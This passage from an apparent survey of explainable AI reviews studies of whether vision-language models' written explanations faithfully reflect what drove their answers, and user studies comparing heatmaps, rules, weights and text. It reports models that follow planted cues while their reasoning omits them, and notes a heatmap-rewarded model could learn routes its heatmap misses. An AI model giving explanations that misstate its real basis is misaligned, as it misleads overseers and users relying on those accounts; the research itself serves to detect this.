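| The model's reasoning without the cues | 30 |
| Only the answer the model gave without the cues | 38 |
| Reasoning without the cues, with the answer removed | 1 |

Good reasoning improved the results greatly, but the answer alone improved them more, and the reasoning helped very little once the researchers had removed the answer from it. So the reasoning apparently helped because it revealed the answer. However, the remaining text was mostly generic strategy, and a more specific description of the image might have helped.

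### Altering the evidence

A simple check is to remove the image. *Mirage Probes* (2026) compares a model's response to an image and a question with its response to the question alone. If the model still writes as though it can see a picture, its description must come from the wording of the question or from patterns in its training data. If it responds similarly when given the real image, that response may come from the same sources, although the comparison can't prove it.

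Images that contradict a model's expectations give a more precise test. *Believing Is Seeing* (2026) reports that models often answer questions about these images from expectation. Blurring the object that contradicts the expectation can change the model's decision, but blurring an equally large area elsewhere does not. Restoring only that object in a blurred image makes the model rely on the image more. Researchers can use these results to identify which part of the image affects the decision and check whether the model's explanation cites the same part.

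In *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing*, Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues (2026) use each model's explanation to decide what to edit in the image. They ask the model a question and then, in the same conversation, ask for an explanation. A language model extracts up to two visual features from the explanation, and an image editor changes them one after the other. Software checks that the image changed in the right place and not much elsewhere. The researchers then ask the original question again.

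In one example, a model justifies its answer by citing the strings of a racket. The editor replaces the strings with a solid surface, but the model repeats its answer and still mentions strings. A language model judges each edit, giving one point if the new answer fits the altered image and another if the new explanation does. The overall score is the share of edits that earn both points.

| Model | New answer fits (first edit) | New explanation fits (first edit) | Both, all edits | Both, spatial questions only |
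|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| GLM-4.6V-106B | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Pixtral-12B | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.22 |

The benchmark has 300 questions about everyday scenes, driving and spatial relations. Explanations failed more often than answers, so some models updated their answer while still citing evidence that was gone. The scoring seems sound, since two people agreed on 88 of 100 edits and the judge matched them on 83 of those 88. But the exact figures depend on the judge. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.54 instead of 0.60 when GPT-5.2 was the judge. Stronger models have appeared since, so these scores don't show how well the best current models would do.

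A failure can occur because the model never used the strings, or because it looked for them but misread the edited picture. The explanation misleads the reader in both cases, but it is clearly unfaithful only in the first.

Passing the test proves less, as Ding and colleagues acknowledge. The answer doesn't have to change if other good evidence remains, since a car without headlights is still recognizable by its tyres. Suppose a model identifies the grebe only from the water, but its explanation mentions the red eye and white neck. An editor turns the eye brown. The model still outputs "western grebe", and its explanation now mentions only the neck. It earns both points, although neither feature ever affected its answer.

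### Planting a cue

Researchers can avoid this uncertainty by adding a cue they know will influence the answer. *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2025) used 100 questions about which of two objects in a photograph is closer to the camera. Each question had two versions, identical except that a cue favoured the right answer in one and the wrong answer in the other. If the model's answer followed the cue both times, the cue must have influenced it, and a faithful chain of thought should mention that influence. A language model then classified each chain of thought by whether it relied on the cue, mentioned but dismissed it, or left it out.

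The textual cues were a hint, asterisks around an option, and the order of the options. The visual cues were a hint written in the image, a thicker box around one object, and the objects' left-right positions. Reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, mentioned cues fairly often, while other models almost never did. Even the reasoning models mentioned visual cues less often than textual ones, and they hardly ever mentioned the thicker box or the positions.

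Balasubramanian and colleagues suspect that models' explanations acknowledge cues that sound reasonable. Two tests without planted cues fit this idea. Models were less accurate at telling water birds from land birds when the background didn't match the bird, and every model's explanations acknowledged using the background at significant rates. Models were also less accurate at judging the hair colour of blond men and of women who weren't blond. Many mentioned gender in their explanations, but none acknowledged using it. These tests compare different photographs, not two versions of the same one, so they show a bias across the set of photographs but not which answers it changed.

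Some chains of thought contained contradictions that could alert a reader to a hidden influence. In one, the model wrote that a refrigerator looked smaller and more distant than a door, then concluded that the refrigerator was closer. Such contradictions were less common with visual cues, where the warning would be most useful.

Rahimiakbar and colleagues examined what happens when a model gets two cues at once. In one example, the model has to name the colour of an eight-sided shape. The shape is purple, but marks on the image, a written hint or both point to the wrong answer, red. The researchers tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 50 scenes for which it had answered correctly without cues.

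| Cues | Chose the endorsed wrong answer | Did so without mentioning any cue |
|---|---|---|
| Marks on the image | 44 | 40 |
| Marks and written hint | 49 | 6 |

Judged by the second column of figures, the explanations became much more honest. But the model made more errors, so an explanation that discloses a cue is not evidence that the model resisted it. The disclosure was also incomplete, since 35 of the 49 wrong answers with both cues came with explanations that mentioned only the written hint. The marks alone had misled the model in all but six scenes, so at least 29 of those 35 explanations left out a cue that had been enough by itself to mislead the model. A reader would expect removing the hint to correct the error, but it usually wouldn't.

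Asking the model for visual evidence and any cues it had noticed eliminated the six remaining cases of silence in a matched set of 40 scenes. The model still chose the wrong answer in 39 of the 40 scenes.

Newer commercial models varied widely when given both cues. GPT-6 Luna followed them in 19 of 22 questions about artistic style and visual similarity, and never mentioned them. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite followed them in 20 of 42 questions about shapes, and mentioned them every time. GPT-6 Luna followed them in none of the 48 questions on recoloured photographs. The samples are small, but they suggest that users can't assume a model that discloses cues in one task will do so in another.

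### Rewarding the model for looking in the right place

Researchers can also compare the region that an explanation refers to with attributions from another method, but Balasubramanian and colleagues note that the attributions may be unfaithful too. If the text mentions a bird's eye and the heatmap highlights the water, either could be wrong.

Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Saliency-R1*, use attributions in training instead. They first need a heatmap that is cheap to compute. A vision-language model splits the image into patches, and attention weights determine how much each patch contributes to the next token. The attribution of a patch p is the sum, over all layers and attention heads, of

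attention weight on p × what p adds to the score of the next token

This counts only direct contributions and drops negative ones. The method traces the route from the image through the written reasoning to the answer by multiplying the weights along each path and adding the products. For example, if a patch has weights of 0.5 and 0.1 for two reasoning tokens, and those tokens have weights of 0.2 and 0.6 for the answer, the patch's combined weight for the answer is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.16.

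The saliency reward is the share of the heatmap's total that lies inside a box that people drew around the relevant part of the image:

saliency reward = attributions inside the box / attributions in the whole image

The model receives up to one point for this, one for a correct answer and one for the right format. It first trains on about 273,000 examples of written reasoning. It then answers each of some 8,000 questions eight times, and an algorithm makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely.

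| Version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Share of heatmap inside the box | Strongest point inside the box |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 19.3% | 24.5% |
| Trained on written reasoning | 23.7% | 29.0% |
| Also rewarded for answers and format | 25.3% | 32.6% |
| Also rewarded for saliency | 30.1% | 38.6% |

The share rose by 10.8 points, but less than half of the increase came from the saliency reward. Some improvement was to be expected, because the reward measures this same share. The gains in accuracy are better evidence that the model made more use of the image. Adding the saliency reward raised average accuracy on nine benchmarks by 1.5 per cent. The original model answered 84.0 per cent of questions about charts correctly, and the trained model answered 88.2 per cent. On MMBench, a general benchmark, accuracy fell from 82.8 to 81.8 per cent.

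The reward doesn't ensure that the text becomes more faithful, or even that it is consistent with the heatmap, because it never compares the words with the heatmap. If the box surrounds a whole grebe and the heatmap covers its neck, the model gets the full reward for writing "because of its red eye". The reward only ensures that the heatmap matches people's judgment of where to look.

Gong and colleagues argue that the reward also discourages answers that bypass the written reasoning, because little information then flows from the image through the text. But the reward is a ratio, so it would stay the same if a shortcut made every attribution, inside the box and outside, ten times smaller.

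Training on a heatmap can also make it less reliable as evidence, because a model rewarded for its heatmap could learn to pass information along indirect routes that the heatmap doesn't count. Before this training, the heatmap did well in tests that removed the most highlighted pixels. Repeating those tests after training would help rule out this problem, and editing the contents of the box would show whether the text changes with the evidence. Ding and colleagues trained a model on 48 of their edited images, but they didn't measure whether its explanations then passed their test more often.

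### What text can express, and how a region helps

Despite these problems, text can express things that a heatmap can't. It can name a property, such as the red color of an eye, where a heatmap only marks the eye. It can also describe a relation, such as one object being behind another, or an absence. When Park and colleagues' model answered that a scene wasn't cloudy, it highlighted some patches of sky, which explained little, but its text gave the reason, that the sky was clear blue, without clouds. Sometimes the heatmap is more informative. When the model was asked whether a surfer was leaning forward, its text mentioned only that he was riding a wave, while the highlighted region made his posture obvious.

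The main objection to text explanations is that false ones read as well as true ones. The model that wrote that a cliff swallow had a red belly produced a fluent sentence, as did the models that described a polygon as red. Text also doesn't mark important pixels, as a heatmap does, so a reader can't test it by deleting them.

Pointing to a region partly answers this objection. *Grounding Visual Explanations* (2018) splits a sentence into phrases such as "red eye" and uses a separately trained model to find each one in the image. That model only has to decide whether a phrase matches what is visible, not write fluent sentences, and it could catch the swallow's red belly. *Believing without Seeing* proposes scoring explanations for visual fidelity, because older measures of text explanations ignored the image.

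However, finding a red eye in the photograph confirms only that the caption is accurate, not that the model used the eye. A region is more useful for showing researchers where to intervene. They can blank out the eye or change its colour and run the model again, as Kanehira and colleagues did with tubes and Ding and colleagues did with edits. If the answer never changes, even when the rest of the bird is hidden too, the sentence did not explain how the model reached its answer. An absence is harder to test because it has no region of its own. To find out whether a model answered "not cloudy" because there were no clouds, researchers have to add clouds to the image.

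## How the forms compare when people use them

Most of the experiments in earlier sections tested one form at a time, with different people, tasks and models, so their scores can't show which form works best. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) compared two forms directly. They trained one small neural network to judge the quality of wines and another to separate edible from poisonous mushrooms, each from six attributes. They then fitted two global surrogates to each network.

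One surrogate, called Weights, is a linear formula like the loan model, with a factor for each attribute. The other, called Rules, is a decision tree with two or three levels of questions.

The researchers recruited 340 people online and assigned each to Weights, Rules or a "Hybrid" condition, in which software randomly picked Weights or Rules for each trial. Participants first did 40 forward trials, in which they predicted the network's answer and then saw it. They then did 40 counterfactual trials, in which they changed one attribute to try to reverse the answer. The explanation was visible in only some trials, so participants had to remember it in the others.

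The researchers chose test cases on which each surrogate agreed with the network 90 per cent of the time. Otherwise, one form might have done better only because its surrogate matched the network more often. The table shows the clearest differences between the forms, as percentages of successful trials.

| Task | Weights | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the answer for wine, from memory | 72.3 | 63.9 |
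| Predict the answer for mushrooms, explanation visible | 65.6 | 78.7 |
| Reverse the answer for wine | 43.6 | 26.8 |

Neither form was better at everything. Rules were easy to apply but hard to remember. Hiding the tree lowered accuracy from 78.7 to 63.9 per cent for mushrooms and from 74.8 to 63.9 per cent for wine, while hiding the weights made no significant difference. Bin Rawshan and colleagues suggest that the tree did well on mushrooms partly because it was slightly smaller there and partly because the attributes affect edibility less linearly.

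Everyone in the experiment saw some explanation and, after each forward trial, learned the network's answer. The results therefore show how the two forms compare, but not how much either adds to practice with feedback. The researchers also excluded about 300 people who failed a comprehension check, so the scores describe only people who could already use the displays.

The wine result in the last row isn't a fair test of form, because fidelity was fixed at 90 per cent only for the original cases, not for the altered ones that participants created. As with LORE's counterfactual rules, a change that only just crosses the tree's threshold may not cross the network's, while a larger change based on a rough idea of the weights might. Participants with rules made smaller changes, and in the researchers' simulations, crossing the tree's thresholds worked very badly for wine. The gap may therefore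 reflect where this particular tree's boundary was.

### A simulated reader

To explain the results, Bin Rawshan and colleagues built CoXAM, a computer model of a person reading an explanation. They based it on interviews with 24 students who described their reasoning aloud. When predicting an answer from weights, some students estimated the total, while others only remembered roughly how strongly each attribute counted and in which direction. Students with rules followed the tree. To reverse an answer, students worked backwards from the total, changed an influential attribute by intuition, changed an attribute enough to cross a threshold in the tree, or repeated a change they had made before.

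CoXAM stores each factor and each part of the tree as an item in memory. The activation of an item is

A = ln(t₁^−0.5 + t₂^−0.5 + …) − mismatches + noise

Here t₁, t₂ and so on are the times since each use of the item, and mismatches measure how much it differs from what the reader is trying to recall. Recall succeeds if A exceeds a threshold. With no mismatches or noise, an item used 4 and 16 seconds ago has an activation of ln(0.5 + 0.25) = −0.29. If it was last used 100 and 400 seconds ago, its activation is −1.90. With a threshold of −1, the simulated reader recalls the item in the first case but not in the second. Following a tree from memory takes several successful recalls in a row, which would explain why hiding the rules hurt performance so much.

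For weights, CoXAM also computes how clear the evidence is:

e = |sum of the contributions| / sum of their absolute values

Contributions of +3, +2 and +1 give 6/6 = 1, while +3, −2 and +1 give 2/6 = 0.33. Lower ratios make the simulated reader slower and more likely to choose wrongly. CoXAM learns to choose strategies by their value, which is the probability of success minus a penalty for the time they take.

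After the researchers tuned CoXAM to each participant, its accuracy in the forward task closely followed people's, with a correlation of 0.91 across 12 conditions and a typical error of 1.8 percentage points. In the counterfactual task, the correlation was 0.72 and the error 5.5 points. These figures measure how well CoXAM fits the participants whose answers the researchers used to tune it, not how well it would predict the results of a new study.

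The simulations suggest that the best way to read a form also depends on the data. Estimating the total gave the right answer for 48.1 per cent of wines, compared with 73.3 per cent for forming a rougher impression of each attribute. For mushrooms, estimating the total did better, with 62.7 per cent compared with 52.8. The researchers attribute this to the size of the numbers, since large values make mental arithmetic harder. CoXAM also repeated an earlier change in about 43 per cent of counterfactual trials with rules. If people did the same, many of their failures came from not using the explanation.

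### Two earlier comparisons

Hase and Bansal's *Evaluating Explainable AI* compared five methods in 2020: LIME, Anchors, prototypes (the most similar known case, with scores for the features behind the similarity), a series of edits that ends in a different decision, and a composite of all four. Thirty-two students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics predicted a model's answers about film reviews and people's incomes, before and after seeing explanations. Right and wrong model answers were equally common, so students couldn't do well just by knowing the correct answers.

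The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points. The two left columns divide the answers by type of data, and the two right columns divide the same answers by task.

| Method | Film reviews | Income table | New cases | Altered cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchors | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototypes | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Series of edits | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
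| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only LIME's gain on the income table and the gain from prototypes on altered cases were statistically significant. Even these are modest evidence, because about one of 20 results would be significant by chance if no method worked. The margins of error were mostly 8 to 13 points, so the study could easily have missed a useful effect.

Anchors and LIME failed in different ways on one film review. The model rated the original review positive and an altered version negative. Anchors gave the word "bittersweet" as the only condition for the positive rating. The altered version had "teary" instead, so the rule no longer applied and students couldn't use it to predict the new rating. LIME gave weights for the words that had changed, but they were so small that a reader would have expected the rating to stay positive.

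The methods in this comparison differed in much more than form. LIME and Anchors choose what to report in different ways, and when prototypes were shown separately, they explained a different network from the one the other methods explained.

Van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021) compared rules with examples in *Evaluating XAI*. Healthy volunteers imagined having type 1 diabetes, and a computer advised them whether to take more or less insulin than usual. One group saw rules, for example that the advice was a lower dose because the temperature was below 10 degrees, and would have been a normal dose above 30 degrees. Another group saw two similar past situations, one where the same advice had proved correct and one where different advice had. A third group saw no explanation.

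In the first experiment, 45 people studied 18 situations and then predicted the advice for 30 new ones. Those who had seen rules were better at naming the factor that decided the advice, but neither rules nor examples significantly improved the predictions. The researchers suspect that the situations were too intuitive, since people without explanations also predicted fairly well. People may also have remembered which factor mattered but not its threshold, as with the decision trees for wine and mushrooms.

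The second experiment measured the decisions of 45 other people. The computer was right in two thirds of cases, and feedback during practice let people learn when it made mistakes. People shown either rules or examples followed the computer's advice more often than people shown no explanation, but they did not make significantly more correct decisions. Each group had only 15 people, so smaller benefits could have gone undetected.

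Van der Waa and colleagues distinguish between how an explanation structures information and how it presents it, for instance as words or a picture. Their experiments varied the structure, which also changed the content, because a rule gives the threshold while two examples only show that it lies between them.

### Text and heatmaps on chest X-rays

In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) measured the accuracy of joint decisions in a more realistic setting. They recruited 85 doctors and medical students who had training in reading chest X-rays but weren't specialist radiologists. Each participant judged 80 X-rays with suggestions from an AI system, such as "pneumonia", that were correct 70 per cent of the time. The suggestion came with no explanation for 20 X-rays, a Grad-CAM heatmap for 20, a sentence of explanation for 20, and both a heatmap and a sentence for 20. The same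 image classifier produced all the suggestions, but participants believed they were using four different systems.

Across all cases, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. But when the AI's suggestion was wrong, accuracy with text alone was 6.2 percentage points lower than with a heatmap alone and 7.3 points lower than with text and a heatmap together. The researchers conclude that text leads to over-reliance.

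Their other figures support a milder version of this conclusion. Participants agreed with 67.3 per cent of suggestions when they saw only text, compared with an average of 63.8 per cent in the other conditions. The extra agreement reduced accuracy when the suggestion was wrong but could improve it when the suggestion was right. When a correct suggestion came with a poor explanation, participants were 6.6 percentage points more accurate with text alone than with a heatmap alone. Some of the study's differences were no longer significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. The direction of the effect is plausible, but a 3.5-point difference in agreement hardly amounts to the "severe overreliance" they describe.

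Overall accuracy can stay the same or rise even when an explanation makes people worse at catching the AI's errors. If an explanation makes doctors 4 percentage points more likely to agree with every suggestion, right or wrong, and 70 per cent of suggestions are right, accuracy rises by 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 4 = 1.6 points. Researchers therefore need to report results separately for right and wrong suggestions.

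The sentences also contained more information than the heatmaps. The researchers had trained the text generator on radiology reports, so it could mention a finding's size or severity and how certain it was, while the heatmap only marked a region. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of using words from the effect of the extra information.

### The same explanations in a dashboard or a chat

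Researchers can isolate the effect of presentation by keeping an explanation's content fixed. Röber and colleagues did this by showing each type of explanation in three displays, and some chatbot studies come close. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025), 306 people assessed ten loan applications. They first decided on their own, then saw an AI system's advice and could change their minds. The advice was correct for 70 per cent of the applications.

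One group saw only the advice. The others could also use the same five kinds of explanation: SHAP scores, a counterfactual, a path through a decision tree, a plot of one column's general effect, and a tool for trying out changes. They got these through a dashboard, a scripted chat with buttons, or a chat run by GPT-4, which could answer questions in free text.

| Result | Advice only | Dashboard | Scripted chat | GPT-4 chat |
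|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct final decisions | 62% | 65% | 67% | 63% |
| Final decisions that agreed with the advice | 74% | 86% | 89% | 89% |
| Wrong first answers changed after correct advice | 35% | 50% | 60% | 48% |
| Correct first answers kept despite wrong advice | 57% | 29% | 23% | 11% |
| Average time | 22 min | 34 min | 52 min | 62 min |

The differences in correct decisions were not significant, and following the advice every time would have been correct 70 per cent of the time. Every kind of access to explanations made people more likely to give up a correct answer when the advice was wrong. This happened significantly more often with the GPT-4 chat than with the dashboard. Another scripted chat steered people back to the columns they had relied on in their first decision, but its results were similar to those of the ordinary scripted chat.

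He and colleagues write in their summary that chats can improve understanding, but their main test did not support this. Questionnaires showed no significant difference between the dashboard and the scripted chats. The researchers also asked people to name the three columns that mattered most, and the GPT-4 group's answers matched the SHAP ranking least well. That group didn't receive exactly the same content as the others because GPT-4 reworded the explanations. GPT-4 is far behind current models, so a newer chatbot might describe the scores more accurately.

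In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) tested whether a chat helps people find a model's errors. They deliberately trained a readable model of bicycle rentals on too little data, which produced implausible patterns such as more predicted rentals in strong wind. All 42 participants saw the same plots of how each column affected the prediction. Half could ask a chatbot about the plots, and the other half could read a fixed list of questions and answers. Participants took the final tests without either kind of help, so the tests measured what they had learned.

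| Result | Chat | Fixed answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in predicted rentals (the model's was 120.6) | 100.7 | 97.9 |
| Correct answers about how the model works (guessing gives 20%) | 50% | 47% |
| Correct answers about where it makes errors (guessing gives 17%) | 34% | 31% |

None of these differences was significant. Kruschel and colleagues don't expect a larger study to change this, but that seems premature, because their statistics are compatible with the chat making people's answers about the model anywhere from roughly 9 points worse to 15 points better. Participants also made little use of the help they had. Both groups beat the model, but they had received feedback on 16 practice cases, and the study had no group without plots or help. They may therefore have done better because of practice and common sense about cycling.

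### What people like and what helps them

The forms rank differently by preference than by performance. On a scale where 1 is best and 4 is worst, the clinicians in Kayser and colleagues' study gave text an average rank of 1.85, text and heatmaps together 2.05, no explanation 2.98 and heatmaps alone 3.11. They also thought the system with heatmaps was 17 per cent less accurate than the one with text, although both used the same classifier. Yet they were better at rejecting wrong suggestions with heatmaps than with text.

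The students in Hase and Bansal's experiment gave LIME and the Composite the highest ratings. LIME helped with the income table, but the Composite had no clear benefit for either the table or the film reviews. For film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 on a seven-point scale went with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. A designer who chose explanations by such ratings might therefore gain almost nothing.

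People's sense of their own understanding was also a poor guide to how well they understood the system. In the insulin study, people who saw rules felt they understood the system better than people who saw no explanation. But across all participants, felt understanding did not correlate significantly with correct predictions (r = −0.01) or with naming the deciding factor (r = 0.19).

On individual X-rays, clinicians rated explanations as more useful when their own decision was correct than when it was wrong, so people don't just prefer whatever misleads them. Ratings contain some information, but too little to replace a test of performance. Trapp and colleagues asked people to rank explanations of a smart home, and Umbrico and colleagues compared rules, radar charts and lists. Both studies are therefore evidence about what people like to read.

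### Are two forms better than one?

Each form leaves something out, so showing several together seems natural. *XALIGN* (2026) describes a visual tool that combines attributions with rules so that users can look for disagreements between them. The six studies of heatmaps with concepts in Müller's review also give some support for combining forms.

The Composite in Hase and Bansal's study combined LIME with three other methods and improved accuracy on the income table by only 0.3 points, compared with 11.3 for LIME alone. The margins of error are wide, but there is no sign that the other three methods added anything to LIME. In the loan experiment, people who had five methods available didn't make significantly better decisions than people who had none. The Hybrid condition with wine and mushrooms provides little evidence about combining explanations, because participants never saw the rules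 and the weights together.

The X-ray study offers the best evidence because it tested text, heatmaps and their combination with the same people. Three radiologists had rated how clinically correct each explanation was. The combination worked best when a correct suggestion came with a good explanation or a wrong suggestion came with a poor one. In those cases, accuracy with the combination was 6.3 points higher than without an explanation, 7.1 points higher than with text alone and 4.5 points higher than with heatmaps alone. The combination's advantage remained after correction for the number of tests.

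When the two didn't match, the combination lowered accuracy by 3.9 points compared with no explanation, although this narrowly missed statistical significance. A doctor who sees a convincing sentence and a sensible heatmap for a disease the patient doesn't have is more likely to accept the diagnosis. A hospital can't use the combination only in the cases where it helps, because it would need to know in advance which suggestions are wrong. Across all cases, the combination was not significantly better than any of the alternatives.

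Combining forms is not always better, but adding a heatmap to text may help people notice some errors. It also adds very little time. Clinicians took 43.1 seconds per image with both, compared with 42.8 with text alone.

Agreement between two forms is also weaker evidence than it looks. If two columns are correlated, such as annual and monthly income, scores and rules could both name the one the model doesn't use. *XALIGN* recommends using subject knowledge to resolve contradictions between explanations, but this favours the more plausible explanation, which isn't necessarily the more faithful one.

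### What each form offers

The table compares the forms. Cells marked (E) are based on an experiment that compared the form with another form or with no explanation. The other cells are based on argument, mostly from how the form works. "Scores" means attributions for words or columns, except in cells marked (E), where it means the global weights for wine and mushrooms.

| | Heatmap | Scores | Subgraph | Counterfactual | Rules | Text |
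|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Yes | Word or column | Nodes and edges | Only what changed | Columns in the conditions | If described |
| Named properties | No | Yes | If nodes have names | In tables and text | Yes | Yes |
| Direction of effect | With signed colours | With signed scores | With signed scores | For the change shown | Side of a threshold | If stated |
| Scope | One image | One case or the whole model | One graph | One case | All cases that meet the conditions | Often unclear |
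| Guidance for action | Little | Better than rules for wine, no clear difference for mushrooms (E) | Little | One change that is enough | Worse than scores for wine, no clear difference for mushrooms (E) | If it names a change |
| Checking it against the model | Hide pixels and rerun | Change values and rerun | Remove edges and rerun | Run the model once | Run the model on matching cases | Edit what it mentions and rerun |
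| Catching wrong advice | Better than text (E) | No comparison | No comparison | No comparison | No clear gain over no explanation (E) | Worse than heatmaps (E) |
| Reading effort | 4 seconds more than no explanation (E) | Easy to remember (E) | High for large graphs | Low for one change | Hard to remember (E) | 7 seconds more than no explanation (E) |

Most cells are based on argument, and experimental results don't always support it. *XALIGN* rates rules "high" and attributions only "moderate" for guiding action, because rules show where the boundaries are. But people reversed the wine network's answer much more often with weights than with rules. The threshold shown in a rule is useful only if it is close to the model's own.

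The table's entries for counterfactuals are also less certain than they look. Counterfactuals should do best at tasks like reversing the network's answer, because they state what to change, but none of these experiments compared them with weights or rules on that task. The table also omits the prototypes and past cases that some of the studies tested. *EUCA* (2021), a framework for designers, describes similar examples as easy to understand but points out that they don't highlight which features to compare. This too is an argument rather than an experimental result, though it is consistent with the insulin study, where examples didn't help people name the deciding factor.

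The ratings in the table assume that whoever produces the explanation is trying to be honest, but researchers have shown that several forms of explanation can be manipulated.
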